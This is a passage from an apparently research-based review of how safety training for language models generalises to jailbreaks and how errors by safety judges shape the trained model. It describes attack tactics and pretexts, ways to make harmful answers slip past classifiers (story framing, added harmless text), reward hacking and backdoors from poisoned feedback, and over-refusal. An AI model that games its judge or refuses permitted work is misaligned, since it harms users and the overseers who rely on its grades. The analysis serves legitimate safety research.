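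The defender trained on fixed attacks quickly became almost perfectly harmless on its own training prompts, but what it learned did not carry over well to other attacks. The comparison with the self-play model does not isolate the effect of the prompts as neatly as the one in CHASE, because the self-play model also practised writing attacks, which may have taught it to recognise them, and it trained on about 50% more samples.

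The study also shows that an automated attacker can produce many prompts that cover few tactics. When the researchers trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, where the defender was trained too, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks.

Self-play reduced the success of live attacks too. On the 14-billion-parameter model, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% and AutoDAN's from 17.0% to 10.5%, according to a grader not used in training. The success rate of X-Teaming, in which an agent plans an attack over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%. These tests compared the trained model with the original, so they show that the whole method worked, but not how much of the gain came from changing the prompts.

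Li and Song (2027), in *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning*, come closer to isolating the attacker's contribution. In their system, MACE, the attacker searches through combinations of 38 rewriting techniques, and the defender trains on what the attacker finds. GPT-4 graded the training responses. For the tests, the researchers averaged GPT-4o's verdicts with the results of a check for standard refusal phrases. Across four older open-weight models and three attacks (PAIR, TAP and GCG, which appends optimized character strings), the average attack success rate was 65.1% without a defence, 11.9% with the best rival defence and 8.8% with MACE.

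They then froze the attacker and left the rest of the system, including the judge, unchanged. Attack success rose "by 12.8%", which could be a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If the rate started at 8.8%, it would have risen to about 9.9% in the first case and 21.6% in the second. The direction agrees with the self-play study, but the size of the effect is unclear.

### Refusing the disguise instead of the harm

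A model can also achieve a low attack success rate on held-out attacks by refusing every disguised request, harmless ones included. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest case in *MAGIC*. They trained an attacker and a separate defender, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the classifier Qwen3Guard as the judge. In one variant, the defender trained only on plain requests. In the other two variants below, the attacker disguised both harmful and harmless requests. The tests again came from WildJailbreak.

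| Training prompts | Harmful answers to disguised harmful requests | Answers to disguised harmless requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.1% | 99.2% | 29.1 points |
| Plain requests only | 12.7% | 49.6% | 36.9 points |
| Disguises from a frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 78.9 points |
| Disguises from an attacker that keeps learning | 19.8% | 96.8% | 77.0 points |

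Training on plain requests alone reduced harmful answers to disguised attacks more than the full method did, but the model also refused half of the harmless requests in similar disguises. It did not have this problem with plain wording, answering 99.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions that sound dangerous. It seems to have learned to refuse strange-looking prompts. Attack success alone would make this look like nearly complete spillover from plain requests to disguised attacks.

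The last column, which subtracts the harmful answers from the harmless ones, measures how well the model distinguishes disguised harmful prompts from disguised harmless ones. Training on plain prompts barely improved this score, while training on disguised prompts more than doubled it. On this evidence, including disguised prompts mainly improved accuracy. Letting the attacker keep learning made little difference to this column but helped on XSTest, where the defender answered 94.5% of the prompts, compared with 81.2% when the attacker was frozen.

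Qwen3Guard was used both to train the defender and to score these tests, so the kinds of harmful answers it missed during training would also count as safe in the table. Wen and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade a separate set of live attacks. The success rates of five attacks ranged from 43.9% to 75.0% against the original model and from 11.3% to 54.7% against the full version of MAGIC. These attacks were absent from training, but the attacker had first been trained on 20 known rewriting strategies, so the disguises may not have been entirely new to the defender.

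The CHASE-trained model overreaches in the same way. It refused none of 100 ordinary prompts, but answered only 44.4% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, and only 8% of those set in games or fiction. Markasserithodi and colleagues consider this a reasonable tradeoff because real jailbreaks so often use fiction. A user might disagree, since such a model would probably refuse to write the story about the aunt and the neighbour's network even if the user wanted no working method in it.

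Spillover measured only on harmful requests is therefore easy to overestimate. A fair test needs harmless requests in the same disguises as well.

### Combined attacks on a released model

Researchers who attack a model trained by someone else can measure how it fails, but they can't see which prompts it was trained on. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When they combined techniques that they describe as having little effect individually, the attack success rate rose from 14.3% to 71.4%. They take this as evidence of mismatched generalization, meaning that the model learned to resist each technique but not the combination.

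The figures are less precise than they look because they count categories of harm. Success rose from one of seven categories to five. The researchers also tested only one of the three techniques on its own, and one pair did as well as all three together.

More data of this kind could show that the model is vulnerable to combinations, but not that combinations were missing from its training. OpenAI released the model's weights but not its training prompts, so similar combinations may have been included, and the judge may have wrongly passed harmful answers to them. The model might also fail even if it was trained on combinations and its answers were judged correctly. Shida and colleagues suggest that the combined demands take up reasoning the model needs to keep track of its safety rules. All three explanations would produce the same jump in the success rate.

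### Evidence that good behaviour spreads

The strongest evidence for wide spillover comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested whether a little training in good behaviour would improve a model in situations it had not practised. They wrote conversations to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, in 12 domains including health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and OpenAI's standard mix made up the rest. The researchers trained a baseline model on the standard mix alone, with the same amount of computation.

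The team then ran 53 tests that other people had built for other purposes, on topics including deception, cheating, safety and health advice. The trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

In a stricter version, all the added conversations were about health, and the tests were about other subjects. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. On programming tasks that could be passed only by cheating, its score for honest behaviour rose from 0.14 to 0.40. In the reverse experiment, the added conversations left out health and science, and the model still improved on tests of health advice.

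In another control, the team kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. The model then showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, whereas it improved significantly on seven of them with the trait reward. Varied prompts alone therefore did not produce the effect.

The trained model refused more often than the baseline, in 23.9% of the alignment test cases compared with 13.2%, and in 2.7% of everyday conversations compared with 1.5%. But refusals do not account for all of its improvement, because it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers looked only at cases where neither model refused. This spillover is broader than what MAGIC's defender got from plain requests.

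Most of the 53 tests, however, are not jailbreaks. They measure whether a model lies, cheats or gives bad advice, usually without anyone trying to make it fail. The closest thing to an attack was a set of instructions telling the model to play a harmful character. An instruction to give bad medical guidance lowered the baseline's average score on five health tests from 0.40 to 0.14, and the trained model's from 0.46 to 0.34. The trained model responded just as strongly as the baseline to an instruction to be especially careful. This experiment used the model trained in all 12 domains, including health, so it tested a new kind of pressure on a subject already covered in training.

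### How both findings can be right

The studies that find wide spillover mostly report how much a model improves on average. But an attacker chooses prompts rather than drawing them at random, and needs only one that works. Suppose training halves the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 20% to 10%. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds falls only from 89% to 65%. Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern with X-Teaming. MAGIC reduced the share of individual attack prompts that worked from 50.7% to 43.0%, but at least one of ten strategies still succeeded for 85.4% of harmful requests, down from 94.9%.

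A model can also improve on its baseline and still be unreliable. The model trained on health conversations nearly tripled its score on the impossible programming tasks but still got less than half of the available marks. This may explain why the two companies' findings seem to conflict. OpenAI's model deceived less in a test of tool use, even though the added conversations did not train it for that, while Anthropic blamed Claude's behaviour as an agent on the lack of tool use in its safety data. Good behaviour in chat could carry over to tool use to some extent and still leave a model that misbehaves too often.

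How far training spreads also depends on the behaviour being trained. A model that has become more honest can be honest in both a medical conversation and a programming task, as long as it can tell what honesty requires in each. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that training shifts broad traits of the character that the model plays, instead of teaching separate responses. If so, updates from very different prompts would overlap considerably in the spillover formula. Refusing a disguised request also requires the model to detect the harm. Strengthening its tendency to refuse harmful requests doesn't help when it classifies the request as innocent, and if it learns to treat every disguise as a sign of harm, it will also refuse innocent requests that are framed the same way.

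There is some evidence for broad traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared many OpenAI models on a large set of alignment tests and found that models that did well on one test tended to do slightly better on others. The average rank correlation between tests was only 0.11, where 1 would mean that two tests ranked the models identically. A single underlying factor accounted for 28% of the variation, more than chance would produce. Such a factor could explain gains across many tests and still have little effect on some specific attacks.

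Model size could also matter, since most of the jailbreak experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The self-play study trained Qwen models of three sizes in the same way. Its nine measures of resistance to harmful requests improved by an average of 33.4% with 3 billion parameters, 39.5% with 7 billion and 44.7% with 14 billion. Larger models therefore improved more on average, the opposite of what Wei and colleagues feared, but on X-Teaming the smallest model improved most. Three sizes of one model family are also weak evidence about models many times larger.

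## What happens when the judge misgrades attacks that are among the prompts?

Comparisons with human labels show that safety judges often misgrade responses to attacks. The effect on the trained model is harder to predict. In some experiments a faulty grader ruined the model, and in others the model did almost as well as one trained with a better grader.

### How often judges misgrade responses

Eiras and colleagues measured how often four open safety classifiers missed harmful responses. They used 100 responses from a public collection, half of them harmful according to a majority of three annotators. A language model rewrote the responses in other styles, and a person who labelled the new versions from scratch agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. In a separate test, the researchers kept the harmful content and added harmless text around it. The table gives the share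 of harmful responses that each judge passed as safe. The last column uses the worse of two ways of adding text.

| Judge | Original responses | Retold as a story | Harmless text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

There were only 50 harmful responses, so each one counts for two percentage points. Small differences therefore mean little, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. WildGuard did best on the original responses, yet it judged every harmful response harmless once the researchers added harmless text.

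The direction in which training would push the policy depends on J, which reflects both how much harm the judge misses and how many safe responses it passes. Retelling the responses as stories lowered J from 0.66 to 0.50 for the HarmBench classifier and from 0.40 to 0.26 for ShieldGemma. According to the theory of Rad and colleagues, these drops would slow training but not change its direction. The added text lowered J to 0.08 for ShieldGemma and to zero for WildGuard, so the policy would learn nothing from WildGuard's grades. This weakness matters in training only if the policy writes responses in that form.

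*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports worse results on responses to real attacks. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. Annotators scored the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. They compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. For the main comparison they chose 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless for each pairing of model and attack. The judges did little better than chance on these responses.

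With equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, a judge's accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so an accuracy of 50% means a J of zero. When the attacker simply asked for the harmful content, the HarmBench classifier graded only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses correctly, a J of −0.10. It graded 58% of the responses from a larger Gemma model correctly, a J of 0.16. Accuracy also varied with the topic and the individual request, and averaged only 70% even on the 41 requests that the judges handled best.

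Stricter or looser thresholds would not have helped much. JailJudge, one of the judges, gives each response a harm score. Depending on the attack, it scored a random harmful response from Llama above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time. Chance would be 50%.

These cases were unusually hard, however, because the annotators saved effort by labelling only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The harmless half of the data therefore consists entirely of StrongREJECT's false alarms. The data leave out most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise, and every harmful response that StrongREJECT missed. The study is good evidence that judges raise false alarms on responses to attacks, but it is much weaker evidence about missed harm, and its accuracy figures do not estimate J over everything a policy writes in training. The annotators also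 counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would not work, so a judge with a different standard would disagree with them even if it applied that standard correctly.

The study also shows how searching against a judge exposes its errors. An attack called Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of any attack before the researchers corrected for false alarms, and the lowest afterwards. Harmlessness training, by contrast, rewards a policy for responses that the judge passes, so the errors the policy could exploit are harmful responses that the judge misses.

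Adding more judges does not solve the problem, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four judges were nearly unanimous on some requests and still usually wrong. Three of them graded 51% to 59% of responses correctly overall, but only 17% to 30% of those that all the other judges had misgraded. Lee and colleagues found a similar overlap in missed harm. Of the 30 harmful responses that Jev confidently passed, Llama Guard 3 also confidently passed 15, when independent errors would have led to an overlap of only about three. WildGuard passed 16 of the 30. A newer version of Jev confidently passed 29 harmful responses, almost as many as the old one.

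### Random errors and persistent errors

A high error rate doesn't necessarily ruin training if the errors are random. Plesner and colleagues reversed all the grades in randomly chosen groups of responses. When they reversed 30% of the groups, Qwen3 8B scored about two percentage points lower on programming problems. Its score dropped substantially only when they reversed 40% or more. In single runs on graduate-level science questions, the model's best score was 60.0% with correct grades and 60.3% with 30% of groups reversed.

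The effect of grading errors also depends on whether they affect whole groups of responses or individual responses. Whole-group errors can cancel out, but reversing the grades of individual responses distorts the comparisons within each group. At the same 10% error rate, the final score was 0.883 with whole-group errors and 0.863 with individual errors, compared with 0.884 without errors. The result for individual errors comes from only two runs.

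Real judges don't err at random, so the researchers also tried replacing the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. With a four-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after about 40 steps and ended at 0.652, while the judge's own grades kept rising. The policy had started at 0.487, so it improved even with the poor judge, though some of the gain may have come from learning to format its answers. The researchers did only one run with each judge, and the judges differed in both the number and the kind of errors they made, so the comparison can't show how much of the damage came from the errors being persistent.

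Egashira and colleagues separated the two by planting known faults in a perfect checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract long decimal numbers. With the perfect checker, the share of correct answers rose from about 20% to 90% in 500 steps. With faulty checkers, some runs reached about the same level later (a delay), some improved but stopped short of it (a plateau), and in others accuracy fell, in the worst cases almost to zero (a collapse).

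| Fault in the checker | What the policy learned to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Solve the problems | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Use another format | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Answer in Chinese (Qwen) or fool the language detector with repeated words (OLMo) | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Get roughly the right answer | Plateau |
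| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Open with that word, then reason mostly correctly | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Write imitation code and make up its output | Collapse |

Rejecting correct answers did no lasting damage because the policy could find other correct answers that passed. Accepting wrong answers was worse, since the policy could then earn full reward without solving the problem. With the checker that accepted near misses, almost every answer passed by about step 50. The grades within each group were then nearly all the same, and training stalled.

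The "Certainly" and "python" checkers had the same kind of fault but very different effects. The policy learned more than the rewarded word. It learned the style of answer that the word usually comes with, and the style that came with "python" was bad at arithmetic. To measure this, the researchers defined the *conditional advantage* of a pattern t:

C(t) = the average of A* over the responses that contain t

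Here A* is the advantage a response would have received from the perfect checker. C(t) is positive if responses with the pattern are better than the others in their group and negative if they are worse.

The team repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as the rewarded pattern, where a token is a word or part of one. Common phrases led to collapse when C(t) was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare phrases with a positive C(t) tended to spread along with the correct answers and also ended in a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative C(t) mostly died out before they could do damage.

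In the example of the aunt and the neighbour's network, a judge that rewards vivid detail would have a negative C(t) if vivid scenes were more likely to include a working method. If the policy wrote such scenes often, this reasoning predicts something like a collapse. If the policy mostly attached warnings to safe answers, a judge that passes anything ending in a warning might only stall training. Nobody has tested either prediction.

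A checker that accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first. It probably taught the models to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

Occasional correct grading helped. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten turned a plateau into something like a delay, but preventing the collapse took correct grading on every second step. The policy usually kept the rewarded habit but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Developers have no perfect judge of harm, though careful human grading of some responses might serve a similar purpose.

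### A weak test suite that did little damage

Egashira and colleagues chose their faults to make the effects easy to see. In the experiment described earlier, on how errors concentrate in certain programming tasks, Zhang studied a fault that occurs in practice. The original tests for these tasks cover few cases, and a wrong program that passes them once will pass every time.

Before the main runs, Zhang registered the hypotheses and the largest acceptable loss, 1.5 percentage points. Zhang then trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, with the same settings except for the tests that decided the reward. One copy had to pass the original tests, about three per task, and the other had to pass a separate set of about 105 per task. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds and scored the trained models on 292 other tasks, always with the larger kind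 of test set.

The weak tests rewarded many wrong programs. About 15% of the programs that passed them failed the larger test set. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these programs and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong (95% interval: 36.4% to 60.5%). Most of the others had failed for reasons such as time limits or faults in the larger test set. The model trained with the weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training.

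On the held-out tasks, though, the model trained with weak tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the other model. The 95% upper confidence bound on the drop was 0.75 points, half the drop Zhang had agreed to accept. The average drop also stayed within that limit for two other small models, one from DeepSeek and one from the Llama family.

The errors did not become more common during training either. Wrong programs were 14.5% of those rewarded early in the run and 15.2% late in it, a difference that could easily be chance. Runs of 800 steps with the two other models also showed no increase, although a moderate one would have been detectable only in the DeepSeek runs. The untrained models already made the same mistakes. For 9 of 11 persistent errors, the wrong programs that passed the weak tests gave the same wrong output at least as often before training as after it. Zhang concludes that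 the reward selected existing mistakes and did not teach new ones.

This is evidence against assuming that every judge gap harms the policy. One reason for the small effect is that J was probably negative on few tasks, since only about 1% of the programs that passed the larger set failed the original tests. Another likely reason is that the errors had little in common. For the largest persistent error, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong differed from one another, and a search for known signs of cheating found none. In the arithmetic experiment, a single habit such as writing imitation code worked on every problem, whereas a mistake that passes the tests for one programming task is unlikely to help with the next.

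Errors by harmlessness judges may be more damaging, because many of them depend on features such as style that recur across prompts. A policy that learns to hide harmful content behind a harmless-looking style on one request could do the same on others.

The experiment also had limited power to detect damage. Training improved both versions by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on one group of held-out tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on the other, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might find weaknesses that these could not. Four hundred steps may also be too few, and the longer runs don't settle this because they covered only two models and reused the same tasks.

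An average over all held-out tasks also understates the risk, since an attacker can target the misgraded requests. The closest equivalent to those requests in this experiment is a group of 47 held-out tasks whose original tests were weak. On these, the Qwen model trained with weak tests scored 1.60 points lower than the one trained with the larger set, but the DeepSeek model trained with weak tests scored 1.39 points higher. Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data and treats it as exploratory.

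### Harmlessness training with a flawed judge

In harmlessness training, a policy can also stay safe on prompts that the judge misgrades. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, deliberately reversed a reward model's preferences on one class of prompts. When the reversed examples made up 0.5% of the data, the reward model already misranked most pairs of responses to these prompts, but the policy stayed safe on them until the share reached about 5%. Safe behavior learned on the correctly graded prompts may have carried over to these prompts and outweighed the bad grades while those were few.

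The best evidence on an ordinary judge's flaws comes from Lee and colleagues. They measured which harmful responses the judge Jev confidently passed, then trained policies against Jev to see whether the policies' harmful responses would shift toward the kinds it passed. A separate classifier, Qwen3Guard, checked the responses during training without affecting the reward. The researchers tracked *passed harm*, the share of all responses to harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard labeled unsafe and Jev passed with at least 93% confidence.

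When the reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm, passed harm fell in all 11 runs, and significantly in seven. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48% of responses to 0.54%. In most runs, harm that Jev could detect fell faster, so passed harm made up a growing share of the harm that remained. A developer who looked only at that share would think the policy was learning to exploit the judge.

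The result changed when the researchers turned the same probabilities into pass-or-fail grades, with a reward of 1 for a probability of harm below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Passed harm then rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs. The attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, still fell from 28.7% to 16.3% and 16.7%, so the benchmark did not reveal the increase in passed harm.

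Small differences in probability may explain why the two rewards worked so differently. Suppose Jev gives seven refusals a 1% probability of harm and one harmful answer 6%. It passes all eight, so the pass-or-fail reward is 1 for each and the policy gets no training signal. With the probability as the reward, the refusals earn 0.99 and the harmful answer 0.94. The group's standard deviation is about 0.017, and dividing by it gives the refusals an advantage of +0.38 and the harmful answer −2.65. Training therefore strongly discourages the harmful answer, even though Jev would have passed it.

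Pass-or-fail grading can also make the harmful answers that Jev misses more common, because when Jev catches one harmful answer in a group, any that it misses get the same reward as a refusal. In the Llama experiments, 92% of groups for harmful prompts gave no learning signal with pass-or-fail grades, compared with 70% to 75% with probabilities. When pass-or-fail groups did give a signal, the differences in reward were much larger than with probabilities.

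It is uncertain how much real harm these figures represent, because Qwen3Guard also makes mistakes. The two annotators mentioned earlier labelled responses from two of the probability-reward runs. Of the responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had classified as unsafe or controversial, only 13.3% were harmful according to the final human label. Nobody checked the pass-or-fail runs this way. The measured rise in those runs was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts. A second reference model, gpt-oss-120b, showed no significant change on those prompts, although it showed a rise overall.

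The human labels also suggest that part of the blind spot is a matter of judgement. Ten of the responses that Jev confidently passed had a final label of harmful, but the two annotators had not independently agreed on any of them. GPT-4o-mini caught none of the ten, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught one.

When WildGuard's probability was the reward, Qwen3Guard detected no change in passed harm, but gpt-oss-120b recorded a rise in both runs. The rise was significant in one of them, from 0.95% to 2.01% of responses. Most of the responses behind that increase began with a refusal and then gave the requested content. Of 310 such responses late in training, Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 unsafe. No person checked them, but if gpt-oss-120b was right, the policy had moved towards a kind of harm that both the training judge, WildGuard, and the main monitor, Qwen3Guard,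 tended to miss.

False alarms probably also made the Llama models over-refuse. In another version, Lee and colleagues sent the responses that Jev was unsure about to GPT-4o-mini for a final grade. In the human-labelled sample, GPT-4o-mini flagged 58% of the harmless responses in this group. The Llama models trained this way refused 49.7% and 39.3% of borderline prompts, compared with 25.6% and 15.7% when Jev graded alone, and their attack success rates were not clearly lower. For Qwen, over-refusal rose with one random seed and fell with the other.

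## What do experiments show when only the prompts or only the judge is changed?

A clean test of the two gaps needs four training runs that differ only in their prompts and judge: one with the old prompts and old judge, one with only the prompts changed, one with only the judge changed, and one with both changed. Most studies ran only two or three of these. The one study below that ran all four changed the harmless prompts, not the attacks.

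### Grader size and the number of prompts

OpenAI made both kinds of comparison in 2024. The largest model Mu and colleagues used was about the size of GPT-4, so their scores are out of date, but the differences between their runs are still relevant.

Their judge combined a grader model with a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness. The grader estimated the probability that each of a list of short statements was true of a response, for example that it contained an apology, a judgemental remark or disallowed content. The system added a weighted sum of these probabilities to the reward model's score. The safety prompts were about 6,700 conversations, which included harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful.

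The team tried graders of four sizes, the smallest using about 0.001% as much computation as the largest. They used each grader to train the same medium-sized policy on the same prompts. Larger graders reduced over-refusal, but the policy's safety stayed about the same.

Figures in the paper's appendix suggest why. They show how often the reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one, with separate rates for requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer.

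| Grader | Statements judged correctly | Ranking errors on requests to refuse | Ranking errors on requests to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 43.8% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Largest | 93.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The smallest grader got most of the statements wrong, yet the reward built on it still ranked the ideal refusal first in about 95% of comparisons. This is because the fitted weights use the grader's probabilities, which can carry information even when its yes-or-no verdicts are poor. So even the weakest grader left almost no judge gap on harmful requests. Its errors were mostly on harmless requests, and the improvement from larger graders was in over-refusal. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a judge misgrades attacks.

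The team also kept the largest grader and varied the fraction of the safety prompts used to train the policy. More prompts made the policy safer and slightly increased over-refusal. The added prompts were of the same kinds as the rest, so this measures the effect of more examples, not of wider coverage. Changing the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts only traded safety against over-refusal.

A much worse judge did affect safety. In one run, Mu and colleagues kept the safety prompts and the supervised fine-tuning but left out the grader, so only the helpfulness reward model scored the responses. On requests that called for a refusal, this reward model did not separate ideal refusals from poor refusals or harmful answers, so its discrimination was close to zero. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that such a judge will not systematically change the harmful share.

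| Medium-sized policy | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 89.7% | 90.0% |
| Safety prompts, helpfulness reward only | 89.2% | 95.6% |
| Safety prompts, helpfulness reward and grader | 94.5% | 93.7% |

As predicted, the policy became no safer when the training set included safety prompts but the judge couldn't grade the responses to them. However, a policy that had no safety data in its supervised fine-tuning rose from 71.1% to 84.9% with the same kind of reward model and no safety prompts. The researchers suggest that helpfulness data teach politeness, which may go along with safety. A reward model that can't detect harm may therefore still reduce it when the policy starts out less safe.

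### A judge that taught the policy to refuse everything

The same study contains an accidental experiment on the judge. As a comparison for their method, Mu and colleagues trained a reward model on experienced annotators' ratings of four responses to each safety prompt. The first policy trained with this reward model got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the test set.

The team traced the problem to the rated responses. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal that the annotators had rated low, so the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. As a result, the reward model scored refusing a harmless request almost as high as answering it helpfully. Safety comparisons were enough to ruin the policy even though they made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

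The team repaired the data without collecting new prompts. They replaced one of the worse responses to each harmless prompt with a stock refusal, then retrained the reward model. With the retrained judge, their largest policy answered 84.4% of the harmless test requests.

Even the repaired judge favored refusals too much. When the team added the grader to it, the medium-sized policy answered 91.7% of harmless requests, up from 75.3%, but the share of its responses without disallowed content fell from 99.3% to 96.2%. The policies trained with and without the grader had the same prompts and supervised fine-tuning, so the difference comes from the judge, apart from chance variation between runs.

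### Sorting failures by policy and judge

In these experiments, the judge erred mostly on harmless requests. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for attacks that the judge misgrades. Their policy was Qwen3-1.7B, first trained for helpfulness alone, and their judge was a public reward model with four billion parameters.

A third language model, whose publisher had removed its built-in refusals, wrote the attacks. It combined a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a plausible request. In one example, a forensic expert asks for detailed steps for faking a video of someone speaking, supposedly to show a jury how easily such evidence can mislead. The model also wrote one harmful and one safe answer to each request.

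The researchers then tested the policy and the reward model separately. The policy answered the request, and another language model graded its answer from 0 (a complete refusal) to 5 (the most harmful response). The reward model scored the two prepared answers. Based on the results, the attacks fell into three types.

| Type | Policy's own answer | Reward model's score for harmful content | Closest match among the gaps | What the attack helped to train |
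|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | High | Judge gap that has not affected the policy | Reward model |
| B | Harmful | Low | Prompt gap | Policy |
| C | Harmful | High | Both gaps | Reward model, then policy |

New prompts alone should help with type B, but type C also needs a better judge. Type A does little harm unless other training makes the harmful answer more common.

The types match the two gaps only loosely, because they describe how the policy and the reward model behave now, and a policy can also fail on an attack it trained on earlier.

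When an attack succeeded, the system became more likely to reuse that attack's persona, tactic or other components, and to use related ones. It found a weakness in the original model in 63.5% of its attempts.

Liang and colleagues repaired the reward model first, because it would then grade the policy's training. They trained it to prefer the safe answer to the harmful one on attacks of types A and C, and added ordinary helpfulness data and examples meant to prevent over-refusal. Its average accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, a public test of reward models, rose from 93.2% to 97.6%. Most of that gain came from one difficult group of requests, where accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8%. They then trained the policy on attacks of types B and C.

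### How much the prompts and the repair each contributed

The team also trained a policy on the new attacks with the original reward model. With the starting model and the fully repaired system, this makes three of the four runs in a complete design. The first two result columns show the share of responses to harmful requests that the evaluator graded 0.

| Training | StrongREJECT | HarmBench | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
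|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness training only | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| New prompts, original reward model | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| New prompts, repaired reward model | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

On HarmBench, the starting model failed on 25% of requests. The new prompts lowered the failure rate to 14%, and repairing the reward model lowered it further to 5%. On StrongREJECT, another collection of harmful requests, the prompts lowered the rate from 21% to 6%, and the repair lowered it to 3%. Over-refusal rose only slightly, so the policy did not achieve these gains by refusing everything.

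Even with the original reward model, the new prompts removed 44% of the failures on HarmBench and 71% of those on StrongREJECT, probably because that model already graded most harmful requests correctly, as its 93.2% on RewardBench suggests. Repairing the reward model as well removed more than half of the remaining failures on HarmBench. These results support a milder claim than Liang and colleagues' argument that training the policy with an unrepaired reward model would "perpetuate the systemic weaknesses".

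The study also compared different prompts under the same judge. The researchers used three earlier attack generators to produce 3,000 successful attacks each, then trained a policy on each set with the original reward model. These policies scored between 0.81 and 0.83 for safety on HarmBench, compared with 0.86 for the policy trained on the researchers' own attacks. They also refused more harmless requests than that policy did, between 13% and 19% of them. A better attack generator therefore improved HarmBench safety by 3 to 5 points, while repairing the judge improved it by 9.

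Two further runs replaced the targeted attacks used to repair both the policy and the reward model. When the system chose attack components at random instead of learning which ones worked, the repaired policy scored 0.88 on HarmBench instead of 0.95. Using a general public dataset of 10,800 safety comparisons also gave 0.88. Both scores are close to the 0.86 from using targeted attacks without repairing the reward model. Repairing both parts therefore helped much less when the examples didn't target the system's own weaknesses. These runs can't show whether the policy or the reward model benefited more from the targeted attacks, because both learned from them.

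Several features of the study make the split between prompts and judge uncertain.

Of the two main runs, the one with the original reward model used 3,000 prompts, and the full system used 4,000 samples, some of which trained only the reward model. The amount of data probably doesn't explain the whole difference in their results, because the full system already reached 0.91 on HarmBench with 2,000 samples.

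The missing run, with a repaired reward model and the old prompts, matters more. Without it, the experiments show what the repair adds once the new prompts are in place, but not what it would achieve alone. The argument that the two gaps multiply depends on the effect of the repair alone. The division into 11 and 9 points also attributes the entire change in the first step to the prompts, including any benefit that the repair alone could have brought.

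All the runs used the same small policy. If the team tested all 400 requests in HarmBench, the nine-point gain from the repair is too large to come from the choice of test requests, but the gain could still vary between training runs. The three-point gain on StrongREJECT is less certain.

Finally, the evaluator was the same kind of language-model judge that had picked out the successful attacks. Three security researchers checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with all of the "safe" verdicts and 96% of the "unsafe" ones. But these responses came from the search for attacks, not from the trained policies, which may fail in ways that are harder for the evaluator to recognise.

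### Replacing the attacker or the judge

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) changed the judge and the source of the prompts separately within one system, AdvGame. Like the self-play methods that widen the prompt set during training, AdvGame trains an attacker along with the defender, but as a separate model.

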